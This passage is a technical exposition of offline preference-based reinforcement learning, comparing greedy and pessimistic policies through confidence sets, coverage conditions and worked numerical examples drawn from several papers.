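In the example with four actions, the third feature is zero for every action and can be left out, so $\Sigma$ is diagonal. Its entries are $1/n$ for the first feature, which only the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ tests, and $(n-1)/n$ for the second. Take $\lambda = 0$, a reference vector of zero, and a radius of $2.5/\sqrt{n}$, and let the learner pick a single action. The penalties are then

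$$2.5\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{n-1}}\ \text{ for } a_1,\qquad 2.5\ \text{ for } a_2,\qquad 0\ \text{ for } a_3,\qquad \frac{2.5}{\sqrt{n-1}}\ \text{ for } a_4 .$$

For $a_1$ and $a_2$, the width grows as fast as the radius shrinks, because no further comparisons test the first feature. For $a_4$, the width stays near 1 as the radius shrinks, so the penalty disappears.

The table gives the scores when the rare comparison is misleading ($a_2$ beats $a_3$) and the estimate of the second weight equals its true value of 0.1.

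| Action | True reward | Fitted reward | Score at $n=100$ | Score at $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.05 | −1.04 |
| $a_2$ | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.14 | −1.14 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.075 |

With 100 comparisons the learner picks $a_3$, which has a gap of 0.1. The score of $a_4$ is $0.1 - 2.5/\sqrt{n-1}$, which becomes positive once $n$ passes 626. From then on the learner picks $a_4$ and has no gap. The greedy policy picks $a_1$ in both cases, with a gap of 1.0.

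Each learner's gap is the sum of the three terms. At $n=100$, the pessimistic learner underestimates $a_4$ by 0.25, its difference in scores is −0.15, and it does not overestimate $a_3$, so its gap is 0.1. The greedy learner estimates $a_4$ correctly and its difference in scores is −1.36, but it overestimates $a_1$ by 2.36, so its gap is 1.

If $a_3$ wins the rare comparison instead, the scores of $a_1$ and $a_2$ fall to nearly −4 and the other two do not change, so the pessimistic choice is the same whichever way that vote goes. This is a disadvantage in small datasets, because in the 73% of cases where the vote is not misleading, the greedy policy usually finds $a_4$ well before the pessimistic one does. The greedy policy still does worse on average, with an expected gap of about 0.27 compared with 0.1 for the pessimistic policy.

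With a radius of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the score of $a_1$ would be about 0.46, and the learner would still pick it. A radius of $2.5/\sqrt{n}$ is enough to prevent this mistake, but the set then contains the true weights in only about two-thirds of large datasets. At $5/\sqrt{n}$ it contains them more than 95% of the time, but the learner doesn't switch to $a_4$ until about 2,500 comparisons. The general formula, with $C = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the proof's value of $\gamma$, gives a much larger radius, which would delay the switch until about 50 million comparisons. These figures hold the estimate of the second weight at 0.1, and random errors in that estimate would make the switching point vary between datasets.

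### Why the learner subtracts a reference vector

Pessimistic methods for observed rewards usually penalise uncertainty about a policy's own value. Comparisons reveal nothing about absolute values, so the same penalty can be enormous even when the data is ample. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and two actions, whose features are $\phi(a_0) = (1,1)$ and $\phi(a_1) = (1,0)$. Every comparison has the feature difference $(0,1)$ or its negative, so

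$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two actions have the same first feature, so comparing them gives no information about its weight. If $v = 0$, the width of $a_0$ is $\sqrt{1/\lambda + 1/(1+\lambda)}$, which is about 100 when $\lambda = 0.0001$ and grows without bound as $\lambda$ approaches zero. If $v = \phi(a_1)$, the vector that enters the width is $(0,1)$ and the width is at most 1. The width then measures uncertainty about how much better $a_0$ is than $a_1$, which the learner can estimate from the comparisons.

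With $v = 0$ both actions have almost the same huge penalty, so the choice between them hardly changes. The guarantee, however, becomes useless.

Subtracting a constant vector $v$ lowers every estimated value by the same amount, so it does not change the greedy policy. It can change the pessimistic policy, because the penalty depends on the distance from $v$, although Zhu and colleagues say that the induced policy stays the same. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data. This would be a bad choice in their own four-action example, where the most common action is $a_2$. With this choice of $v$, the scores of $a_3$ and $a_4$ are well below zero whichever way the rare vote goes, because that vote is the only evidence linking them to $a_2$. The learner would pick $a_2$ in small datasets and $a_1$ in large ones, with a gap of at least 1.0 at every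 size.

The theorem still holds in this case, but the oracle policy's width, measured from $a_2$, grows like $\sqrt{n}$ and cancels the shrinking radius. A reference is useful only if the comparisons connect it well to the oracle policy, however common it is in the data.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, use a reference policy for a related purpose. They study numerical rewards that may contain an arbitrary shift for each prompt, which they remove by subtracting the reference policy's average reward on that prompt. They show that bounding the error in these centred rewards is enough to bound the gap for both greedy and pessimistic policies.

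### FREEHAND, the general version

The ellipsoid and the closed form depend on linear rewards. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to general classes of reward functions, which can include neural networks. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, compares whole trajectories and allows the reward to depend on the entire trajectory. In the basic version, the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions.

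FREEHAND begins by finding the reward function in a class $\mathcal{G}$ that makes the observed votes most probable. It then keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a slack $\zeta$ of the maximum:

$$\mathcal{R}_n = \Big\{ r \in \mathcal{G} : \sum_{i=1}^n \log P_r(y_i) \;\ge\; \max_{r' \in \mathcal{G}} \sum_{i=1}^n \log P_{r'}(y_i) - \zeta \Big\}.$$

Here $P_r(y_i)$ is the probability of vote $i$ if $r$ is the true reward. The set is automatically wide where there is little evidence. Suppose that $\zeta = 2$ and raters chose one response over another in 73 of 100 comparisons. Reward differences between about 0.56 and 1.46 then stay in the set. If raters compared the two responses only once, every difference from about −1.9 up to the cap stays in, so the response they preferred may still be much worse.

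The last step is max-min planning. FREEHAND returns the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_n} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \Big),$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference distribution over trajectories. The subtraction has the same purpose as the reference vector. With linear rewards, the average features under $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are exactly the vector $v$.

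Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy falls short of a target policy by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\, C_r^2\, \kappa^2 \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a universal constant and $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class. For linear rewards, $\log\mathcal{N}$ is proportional to $d$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The factor $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities, so it corresponds to $1/\gamma$. The coefficient $C_r$ replaces the width. It is the largest ratio, over reward functions in the class, between the average error in the target policy's advantage over the reference and the root-mean-square error on pairs like those in the dataset.

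The result assumes that the class contains the true reward and that rewards are bounded. Its proof uses the same three terms as the linear case, but must also show what being in the set implies about a reward. With high probability the set contains the true reward, and every other member predicts nearly the same choice probabilities as the true reward on pairs like those in the data. Dividing the error in these probabilities by the smallest slope bounds the error in reward differences.

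FREEHAND also has a guarantee that does not depend on how well the data covers the oracle policy. A policy that reproduces the reference distribution scores zero under every reward function, because the two expectations cancel. The learned policy has the highest worst-case score, so its worst-case score is at least zero. If the true reward is in the set, the learned policy is no worse than the reference. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons as the reference, so that the learned policy is at least as good as that part of the data. The learner can estimate the reference term from the recorded trajectories, which adds an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

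This guarantee is more useful when the reference is better. If almost all the data comes from poor behaviour, as in the four-action example, a guarantee of being no worse than the reference is weak.

### Choosing from the set, and the cost of doing it exactly

The order of the maximum and the minimum can change which policy is chosen. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) distinguishes max-min planning, which chooses the policy with the best worst case, from a value-centred rule, which adopts the most pessimistic plausible value function and acts on it. Suppose two reward functions remain plausible. One gives actions $x$ and $y$ rewards of 0.50 and 0.52, and the other gives them 1.40 and 0.40. The value-centred rule adopts the first function, because its best reward is lower, and picks $y$. It loses 1.0 if the second function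 is true. Max-min planning compares worst cases of 0.50 for $x$ and 0.40 for $y$, so it picks $x$ and loses at most 0.02.

A learner could minimise its worst-case gap instead of maximising its worst-case value. This can lead it to choose a different action given the same intervals. Jiang and Xie give an example in which two actions have the same worst-case gap, and choosing between them at random halves that gap.

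Exact max-min planning is computationally hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. The least favourable reward function depends on the policy, so the learner has to search the confidence set again each time the policy changes. With neural networks, that search has no closed form. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the problem gets harder when the environment's dynamics are also unknown. FREEHAND then has to optimise over policies, reward functions and dynamics in three nested layers. Kang and Oh replace the explicit confidence set with a game between a policy and a reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the linear confidence set and its worst-case objective to justify a regulariser for practical reward models.

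## Coverage decides whether the gap vanishes

The gap between the pessimistic and oracle policies is at most $2R_n\,w(\pi^\star)$, where $R_n$ is the radius of the confidence set and $w(\pi^\star)$ is the width of the oracle policy. The radius shrinks as the dataset grows, but the bound doesn't shrink if the width grows just as fast.

A dataset covers a policy if the policy's width stays bounded as the dataset grows. Single-policy coverage means the dataset covers one target policy, usually the oracle policy, while all-policy coverage means it covers every policy the learner might choose.

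### Coverage by counts

With observed rewards and no shared features, coverage is a matter of counting. Chen and colleagues define it for a choice among $A$ actions. Let $d(a)$ be the share of records that concern action $a$. The coefficient for the best action is $C^\star = 1/d(a^\star)$, so it is 10 if the best action makes up a tenth of the data. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic choice from $N$ records has a gap of at most

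$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^\star\log(4A/\delta)}{N}},$$

provided that $N \ge 8C^\star\log(2/\delta)$. Since $N/C^\star$ is the expected number of records of the best action, the other actions enter the bound only through the logarithm of how many there are.

All-policy coverage depends on the action that is rarest in the dataset. With 1,000 actions, at least one makes up 1/1,000 of the data or less, so the all-policy coefficient is at least 1,000 for any dataset, while the coefficient for the best action can be as low as 1. The difference is larger in tasks with several steps. Jiang and Xie describe a tree in which every sequence of choices leads to a different place. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 paths, so the all-policy coefficient is at least 1,024, although a dataset of expert behaviour could cover the best path perfectly.

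With comparisons, the number of times a response appears is not enough. Draw a graph with a point for each response and a line between any two that raters have compared. Zhu and colleagues note that if every response has its own free reward, the data can determine all the reward differences when this graph is connected. How precisely it does so depends on the links. If a single chain of comparisons joins two responses, the squared width of one measured from the other is

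$$w^2 = \sum_{e} \frac{1}{p_e},$$

where $p_e$ is the share of all comparisons made on link $e$ of the chain. Suppose half the comparisons are of A with B and 2% are of B with C. The squared width of C measured from A is then $2 + 50 = 52$, and nearly all of it comes from the weak link. More comparisons of A with B would hardly help.

Almost every response in language-model datasets is unique, so the graph of compared responses splits into thousands of separate pairs, and count-based coverage fails for almost any policy.

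### Coverage in feature space

With linear rewards, a policy's width, $\|\Sigma^{-1/2} m_\pi\|_2$, can be small even if the dataset contains none of the policy's responses. The width depends on whether the compared responses differ in the features where the policy differs from the reference.

Jiang and Xie describe three versions of coverage for observed rewards, from strict to lenient. The strictest bounds the ratio of each action's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data. The second requires only that the data vary in every combination of features that the policy's actions use. The most lenient requires this only for the policy's average feature vector. For comparisons, the squared width is the equivalent of this third version.

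The four-action example shows how much coverage measured by counts can differ from coverage measured by features. It has $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ and one of $a_2$ with $a_3$. The reference vector and the feature vector of $a_3$ are both zero. The figures below are for $n = 10{,}000$.

| Action | Comparisons it appears in | Width |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 9,999 | 100 |
| $a_2$ | 10,000 | 100 |
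| $a_3$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | 0 | 1 |

Raters never see $a_4$, so its count-based coefficient is infinite. Yet its width stays near 1, because $a_4$ differs from $a_3$ in exactly the feature that separates $a_1$ from $a_2$. The widths of the two most common actions grow like $\sqrt{n}$, so this dataset has single-policy coverage of the oracle policy but not all-policy coverage.

The coverage of $a_4$ depends on both the data and the linear reward model. If the second feature were worth something only in combination with the first, 9,999 comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ would give no information about $a_4$. If each action had its own free reward, $a_4$ would be an isolated point in the graph. A more restrictive reward model makes coverage easier to achieve but is more likely to be wrong.

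Shared features can also make all-policy coverage achievable. If the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ stays above some $c > 0$, every policy's width is at most $\|m_\pi\|_2/\sqrt{c}$. Jiang and Xie describe environments with $d$-dimensional structure in which a suitable dataset keeps every policy's coefficient below $d$ times the number of actions, regardless of the number of states.

Changing how often raters make each comparison in the four-action example produces three different outcomes. The table gives the expected gaps as $n$ grows when the pessimistic learner uses a radius of $2.5/\sqrt{n}$.

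| $a_1$ with $a_2$ | $a_2$ with $a_3$ | Greedy gap | Pessimistic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of comparisons | 5% of comparisons | 0 | 0 |
| $n-1$ | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | $n-1$ | 0.05 | 0.1 |

### When every relevant comparison recurs

Suppose pairs come from a fixed source, and 5% of them compare $a_2$ with $a_3$. Evidence about both weights now accumulates. The widths settle at about 4.6 for $a_1$, 4.5 for $a_2$ and 1.03 for $a_4$. The greedy bound is then at most $5.6R_n$ and the pessimistic bound is about $2.1R_n$, so both go to zero at the same rate.

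The greedy policy makes its serious mistake only if $a_2$ wins most of its comparisons with $a_3$. The chance of this is 27% after one comparison, about 12% after five and 0.7% after 25. If 5% of the comparisons in a dataset are between these two actions, the dataset needs about 500 comparisons to include 25 of them.

The same reasoning applies whenever the comparisons that recur at a fixed positive rate determine all the reward differences between responses the learner might choose, even if raters don't compare every pair directly. Estimation errors and penalties shrink as the data grow. Once they are small relative to the difference in reward between the best response and the next best, the greedy and pessimistic policies make the same choice.

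Before that point, pessimism can be a disadvantage. With 660 comparisons, 33 of them between $a_2$ and $a_3$, the greedy policy picks $a_4$ in about 89% of datasets. The pessimistic policy picks it in only about half, because the estimated reward of $a_4$ must exceed a penalty of 0.1, and the true reward of $a_4$ is also 0.1. When either policy doesn't pick $a_4$, it nearly always picks $a_3$ and loses 0.1.

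### When the data covers the oracle policy but not every alternative

With a single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$, the greedy policy picks $a_1$ whenever that comparison is misleading. Chen and colleagues give a simpler case with observed rewards. One action has a mean reward of 1 and appears in every record but one. The remaining record contains the other action, which has a mean reward of 0. The noise in each record has standard deviation 1. In large datasets, the greedy policy picks the worse action about 16% of the time. Their pessimistic rule with $\delta = 0.05$ subtracts about 3.2 from the single observation, so it picks the worse action only if that action's observed reward exceeds 4.2, which has a probability of about 1 in 70,000.

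Both examples keep exactly one rare record as the dataset grows. A fixed source can also leave the greedy policy permanently wrong if it never makes the decisive comparison. Suppose raters only compare $a_1$ with $a_2$. The votes then contain no information about the first weight, $\theta_1$, so every value within the cap fits equally well. Zhu and colleagues allow the estimate to be any of the best-fitting weight vectors. If the fitting routine returns a positive $\theta_1$, the greedy policy picks $a_1$ at every dataset size. A routine that returns the shortest best-fitting vector would give $\theta_1 \approx -0.05$ and the right choice, though the votes don't favor that value.

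The choice of routine doesn't affect the pessimistic learner. With $\lambda = 0$, the confidence set contains all the equally good values of $\theta_1$, down to about −1.46. The worst-case reward of $a_1$ is therefore near −1.4, well below that of $a_3$, which is zero. The learner picks $a_4$ once the comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ establish that the second weight is positive.

Only pessimism has a guarantee here, although a greedy learner may still choose well. When rewards are observed, Jiang and Xie's bound for a greedy learner depends on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy, while their bound for a pessimistic learner depends on the oracle policy's coefficient. Both bounds grow with the square root of the coefficient, so if the coefficients are 2,000 and 2, the greedy bound is about 32 times as large.

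### The oracle property

Jin and colleagues call this kind of guarantee an oracle property, a term from statistics for a method that performs as if it had been told in advance which parts of a problem matter. Their clearest case is a task with observed rewards, finitely many states and deterministic transitions. Let $(s_h^\star, a_h^\star)$ be the state and action at step $h$ of the optimal path, and let $N_h$ count how often the data contains a given pair at that step. The pessimistic policy's gap is at most

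$$2\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_h(s_h^\star,a_h^\star)+\lambda}},$$

where $\beta$ scales the penalty. For a two-step path whose pairs appear 400 times and 25 times, the sum is about 0.25. Pairs off the path do not enter the sum, whether the data contains them once or a million times.

Someone who knew the optimal path and only had to estimate its rewards and transitions would make errors of the same order, $1/\sqrt{N_h}$. The pessimistic learner's algorithm takes neither the path nor its coverage as an input.

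A dataset can cover the optimal path even if most of its actions are poor. If a data collector took the best action a tenth of the time and poor actions otherwise, the gap for the collector's own policy would stay large, while the pessimistic policy's gap would go to zero. Jin and colleagues also prove bounds of the same order in the dataset size for a dataset that covers only the optimal path and for one that explores every direction in feature space, so the extra exploration does not improve the pessimistic learner's rate in this analysis.

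A user cannot compute the oracle bound, though, because it depends on the coverage of the oracle policy, which is unknown. If the features and prompts are known, the user can compute the width of any given policy and so check all-policy coverage. Checking single-policy coverage requires knowing which policy is the oracle. If $a_1$ has a width of 100, the user can tell that the greedy policy is at risk, but not whether the pessimistic policy is close to optimal.

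Research on choosing treatments from past records has reached a similar result. In that research, "overlap" means the probability that the data collector would take the action a policy recommends, and the usual theory assumes that this probability is not too small for any action. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. Its method estimates each policy's value by reweighting observed outcomes, subtracts a bound on the estimate's error, and picks the policy with the highest result. The guarantee depends on overlap for the optimal policy and on the complexity of the set of candidate policies.

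In this setting, the collector can change its behaviour over time, so coverage may become uneven. For example, a company that tests several treatments may stop using those that look poor, and their probabilities then fall towards zero. The gap still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ records if the probability of the optimal action stays above a fixed level, however quickly the other probabilities fall. If the probability of the optimal action also falls towards zero, the guarantee weakens. The method needs the collector's probabilities but no model of rewards, and it cannot value an action that the collector never takes. It could not have found $a_4$, which a learner can evaluate only by assuming that rewards are linear in the features.

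### When the data does not cover the oracle policy

Now swap the counts in the four-action example, so that raters compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ once and $a_2$ with $a_3$ the other $n-1$ times. The estimate of $\theta_1$ converges to its true value of −1, and a single vote determines the estimate of $\theta_2$. Because one vote always pushes an estimate to the cap, $\theta_2$ must satisfy

$$1 + \theta_2^2 + (\theta_2-1)^2 = 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_2 \approx 1.62 \ \text{ or } \ \theta_2 \approx -0.62.$$

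The true value is 0.1, so raters prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$ with probability $\sigma(0.1) \approx 0.52$. The table shows what happens in large datasets. The last column uses a radius of $2.5/\sqrt{n}$.

| Action | True reward | Fitted if $a_2$ beats $a_1$ | Fitted if $a_1$ beats $a_2$ | Pessimistic score if $a_1$ beats $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | −0.9 | −1.62 | 0.62 | −1.88 |
| $a_2$ | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
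| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | 0.1 | −0.62 | 1.62 | −0.88 |

The greedy policy picks $a_4$ if $a_1$ wins the vote and $a_3$ otherwise, so its expected gap is $0.48 \times 0.1$, or about 0.05. The pessimistic policy picks $a_3$ whichever way the vote goes, so its gap is 0.1. More comparisons of $a_2$ with $a_3$ will never reduce that gap.

No other method can guarantee finding the best action here. Suppose a second problem is identical except that $\theta_2$ is −0.1, which makes $a_4$ worse than $a_3$. The votes between $a_2$ and $a_3$ have the same distribution in both problems. Only the single informative vote differs, with $a_1$ winning it with probability 0.525 in one problem and 0.475 in the other. Any method's chance of picking $a_4$ can therefore differ by at most 5 percentage points between the two problems, so every method has an expected gap of at least 0.0475 in one of them.

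Zhu and colleagues prove a general lower bound. Among problems in which the oracle policy's width is at most $\Lambda$, every method has a worst-case gap of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. Their result allows $\Lambda$ to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, in which case the bound no longer shrinks as $n$ grows.

Pessimism does still guarantee something. The proof of its bound works for any comparison policy, so the learned policy satisfies

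$$\text{gap}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\Big(\big[J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi)\big] + 2R_n\,w(\pi)\Big).$$

As $n$ grows, the second term vanishes for every policy that the data covers. The remaining gap is at most the difference in value between the oracle policy and the best covered policy. In the example, the best covered policy picks $a_3$, which is 0.1 worse than the oracle's choice, and the pessimistic learner also picks $a_3$. With many prompts, the best covered policy may match the oracle on some and use a safer response on the rest.

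The greedy policy's expected gap of 0.0475 is the lowest that any rule can guarantee across the two problems. The pessimistic policy has a gap of 0.1 in one and 0 in the other, but it never does worse than $a_3$. If $\theta_2$ were −0.6, the greedy policy would pick $a_4$, with its reward of −0.6, about 35% of the time. If $\theta_2$ were +0.6, the greedy policy would fail to pick $a_4$ about 35% of the time, and the pessimistic policy would never pick it. A learner would be greedy to minimise its average gap over both possibilities, and pessimistic if it must not fall below a known fallback.

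*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports a similar result for observed rewards. Its simulations draw many synthetic problems from a prior distribution, and the greedy policy does better on average than one that subtracts a confidence width. One would expect this if the learner's prior is correct, because the action with the highest expected reward given the data is then the best choice on average, and a penalty that changes the choice can only lower the average. The result gives no guarantee for a learner who has a wrong prior or cares more about a single problem than the average.

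The greedy policy also benefits from how the swapped example is set up. The fitted reward of $a_1$ is always 1 lower than that of $a_4$, so a misleading vote can't make the greedy policy choose $a_1$. If the comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ were also rare, the greedy policy could again end up with $a_1$ or $a_2$. So a lack of coverage of the oracle policy isn't enough to make the greedy policy the better choice.

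### A vanishing gap does not settle which policy the learner picks

All these bounds concern the value of the learned policy and don't imply that it chooses the same responses as the oracle policy. If two responses to a prompt are tied for best, the learner may switch between them indefinitely as new comparisons arrive, while its gap on that prompt stays zero.

Near-ties have a similar effect. Define the margin of a prompt as the difference in true reward between its best response and the next best. If every margin is at least $g > 0$, each wrong choice costs at least $g$, so

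$$P_{s\sim\rho}\big(\hat\pi(s)\neq\pi^\star(s)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\text{gap}(\hat\pi)}{g}.$$

With a gap of 0.01 and margins of at least 0.1, the learned policy differs from the oracle on at most 10% of prompts. If margins can be as small as 0.001, the inequality gives no information. When only a few prompts have small margins, we can count them separately. For example, if 5% of prompts have margins below 0.1 and the gap is still 0.01, the two policies differ on at most 15% of prompts, which includes the 5% with small margins and up to 10% more.

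In the four-action example, a wrong choice loses at least 0.1. Any bound below that guarantees that the learner picks $a_4$, so convergence in value implies convergence of the policy. A language model answers an open-ended range of prompts, and many of these prompts have several answers of almost equal quality. In that setting, the gap can vanish without the learned policy converging to the oracle's answers.

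The gap is also an average over the prompt distribution $\rho$. A prompt with a probability of one in a million adds only 0.00001 to the gap, even if the policy's answer to it is 10 units worse than the best one. The policy can stay wrong on prompts that never occur under $\rho$ without affecting the gap.

### What the limit requires

For linear rewards, the claim that the pessimistic policy's gap vanishes depends on four premises.

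- **Correct reward class.** Some weight vector within the cap must reproduce the true reward differences. Zhu and colleagues also analyse nonlinear rewards, but their error bound then contains a term that does not shrink with $n$, and they leave its removal as an open problem. FREEHAND's bound for general reward classes does vanish.
- **Correct preference model.** Raters' votes must follow the Bradley-Terry model, or another known model, with independent errors. If either of these first two premises fails, the estimate can converge to the wrong reward.
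- **Bounded width.** The comparisons must keep covering the oracle policy as the dataset grows. When raters compare whole trajectories, this can mean covering entire trajectories. A KL penalty, which keeps the learned policy near a reference policy, can supply some of the coverage.
- **A valid radius that shrinks to zero.** The confidence set must contain the true reward with high probability. If the radius is too small, the learner may overestimate a poorly covered policy. If it does not shrink, the learner may keep a safe choice such as $a_3$ forever.

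The proof works under a slightly weaker condition than bounded width. The gap vanishes if the product $R_n\,w(\pi^\star)$ goes to zero, and the radius $R_n$ shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so the width may grow as long as it grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the number of comparisons that test the decisive feature grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so that a thousand test it in a dataset of a million, or 0.1%. The width then grows as $n^{1/4}$, and the product shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$. The gap can therefore vanish even if the share of comparisons that test the feature falls, provided their number keeps rising without limit.

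The probability of failure, $\delta$, must also go to zero. With $\delta$ fixed at 0.05, the theorem allows a 5% chance that the bound fails, however large the dataset. The learner can set $\delta = 1/n$, which replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ in the radius with $\log n$. This has little effect on how fast the radius shrinks. With ten features, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log n$ but still makes the radius about 27 times smaller.

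## Does robustness matter most where data is scarce?

Greedy and pessimistic policies choose the same responses once every relevant comparison has been repeated many times in the data. With fewer repeats, their choices can differ, and intuitively caution should be most valuable where data is scarcest. The argument for this has three premises.

1. The error in an estimated reward difference shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons that test it.
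2. A policy that maximises estimated reward tends to pick overestimated options, and the largest overestimates come from the smallest counts.
3. Picking an overestimated option can be very costly.

If all three hold, guarding against the worst plausible reward should change decisions most, and help most, where counts are low.

### Repeating the rare comparison

The four-action example fits this argument well. Suppose raters compare $a_2$ with $a_3$ a total of $k$ times instead of once, and compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ often enough to fix the second weight at its true value of 0.1. The greedy policy then has a gap of 1.0 whenever $a_2$ wins most of the $k$ comparisons. With $p \approx 0.27$ for each one, the chance of this for $k = 3$ is

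$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.18.$$

The table gives the figures for other values of $k$ in large datasets. The pessimistic learner uses a radius of $2.5/\sqrt{n}$.

| Comparisons of $a_2$ with $a_3$ | Chance that the majority misleads | Expected greedy gap | Expected pessimistic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
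| 25 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |

The penalty on $a_1$ is about $2.5/\sqrt{k}$, so the pessimistic learner picks $a_1$ only if the estimate of $\theta_1$ exceeds that amount. With one or three comparisons this cannot happen, because the cap on the weights keeps the estimate at 1.36 or below. With five, the penalty is 1.12, and the estimate exceeds it if the vote is 4–1 or 5–0 for $a_2$. The pessimistic learner therefore does slightly worse with five comparisons than with three. Its advantage over the greedy policy still falls at every step, from 0.27 with one comparison to less than 0.01 with 25.

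### Noise and uneven counts

The error depends on the outcome's variance as well as the count. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a two-part penalty for learning from observed rewards. One part is the square root of the ratio of the outcome's variance to the count, and the other is proportional to one over the count. In a deterministic environment the variance is zero, so only the second part remains and the error shrinks much faster than under the square-root rule.

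Less noisy votes can make reward differences harder to estimate, because raters almost always choose the same response when the difference is large. If raters prefer one response with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated difference after $k$ comparisons is about $1/\sqrt{k\,p(1-p)}$. Estimating a difference of 5 as precisely as a difference of 0 would take about 38 times as many comparisons. Most of that imprecision is harmless, because the votes leave little doubt about which response is better.

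Low counts matter only if they are uneven. If a learner has observed every option the same number of times, even just once, the pessimistic rule subtracts the same penalty from each and picks the same option as the greedy rule. If one option has 10,000 observations and another has one, the penalties differ greatly and the two rules may pick different options. Yin and colleagues report that when the data covers every state and action, the greedy method attains the best possible worst-case rate.

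So the k-comparison example depends on the learner knowing little about $a_1$ but having a well-tested alternative in $a_4$. If the learner had equally little evidence about both, a penalty would do little to separate them.

### Scarcity that does no harm, and scarcity that caution cannot fix

Missing data is harmless if no candidate policy would use it. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a state that no policy can reach. Some measures of coverage depend on the rarest state and action in the data, so they imply that learning would need infinitely many samples, even though no policy ever has to act in that state. Similarly, if all the candidate answers to a prompt are in English, it does not matter that raters never compared an English answer with a French one.

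Missing data about an answer is also harmless if the learner can already rule that answer out. When the highest plausible reward of one answer is below the lowest plausible reward of another, more comparisons of the worse answer would not change the choice.

In other cases the missing evidence matters a great deal, but caution cannot replace it. Xiao, Lee and their coauthors study tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, in which the data-collecting policy must be fixed in advance. Even with the best such policy, the number of episodes needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ grows at least in proportion to $A^{\min(S-1,H)}/\varepsilon^2$. With two actions, 20 steps and at least 21 states, $A^{\min(S-1,H)}$ is about a million. Their upper bounds for the greedy and pessimistic methods both nearly match this lower bound, and they do not expect pessimism to have a major advantage in the worst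 case. The data may contain almost nothing about the best sequence of actions, and penalizing other sequences does not reveal it.

### Good options that nobody tried

An option with little data may be much worse than it looks, but it may also be much better than the alternatives. Guarding against the first possibility makes a pessimistic learner miss the second.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare the two risks for a learner that observes rewards and must pick one option. They study rules that pick the option with the highest value of

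$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average observed reward of option $i$ and $n_i$ is its count. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule, which favours options with little data.

Suppose one option has a mean reward of 0.5 and 10,000 records, and a second has a single record, with noise of standard deviation 1. The table shows the expected gap of each rule ($\alpha$ = −2, 0 or 2) when the second option is bad and when it is good.

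| Rule | Second option has mean 0 | Second option has mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.003 | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Optimistic | 0.47 | 0.003 |

The choice of rule matters in both columns because the second option has only one record. The pessimistic rule does much better than the greedy one in the first column and much worse in the second, and the learner cannot tell from the number of records which column applies.

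Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 options. The pessimistic rule did best when the data collector often picked the best option or the tenth best. The optimistic rule did best when the collector rarely tried the good options and often tried the others.

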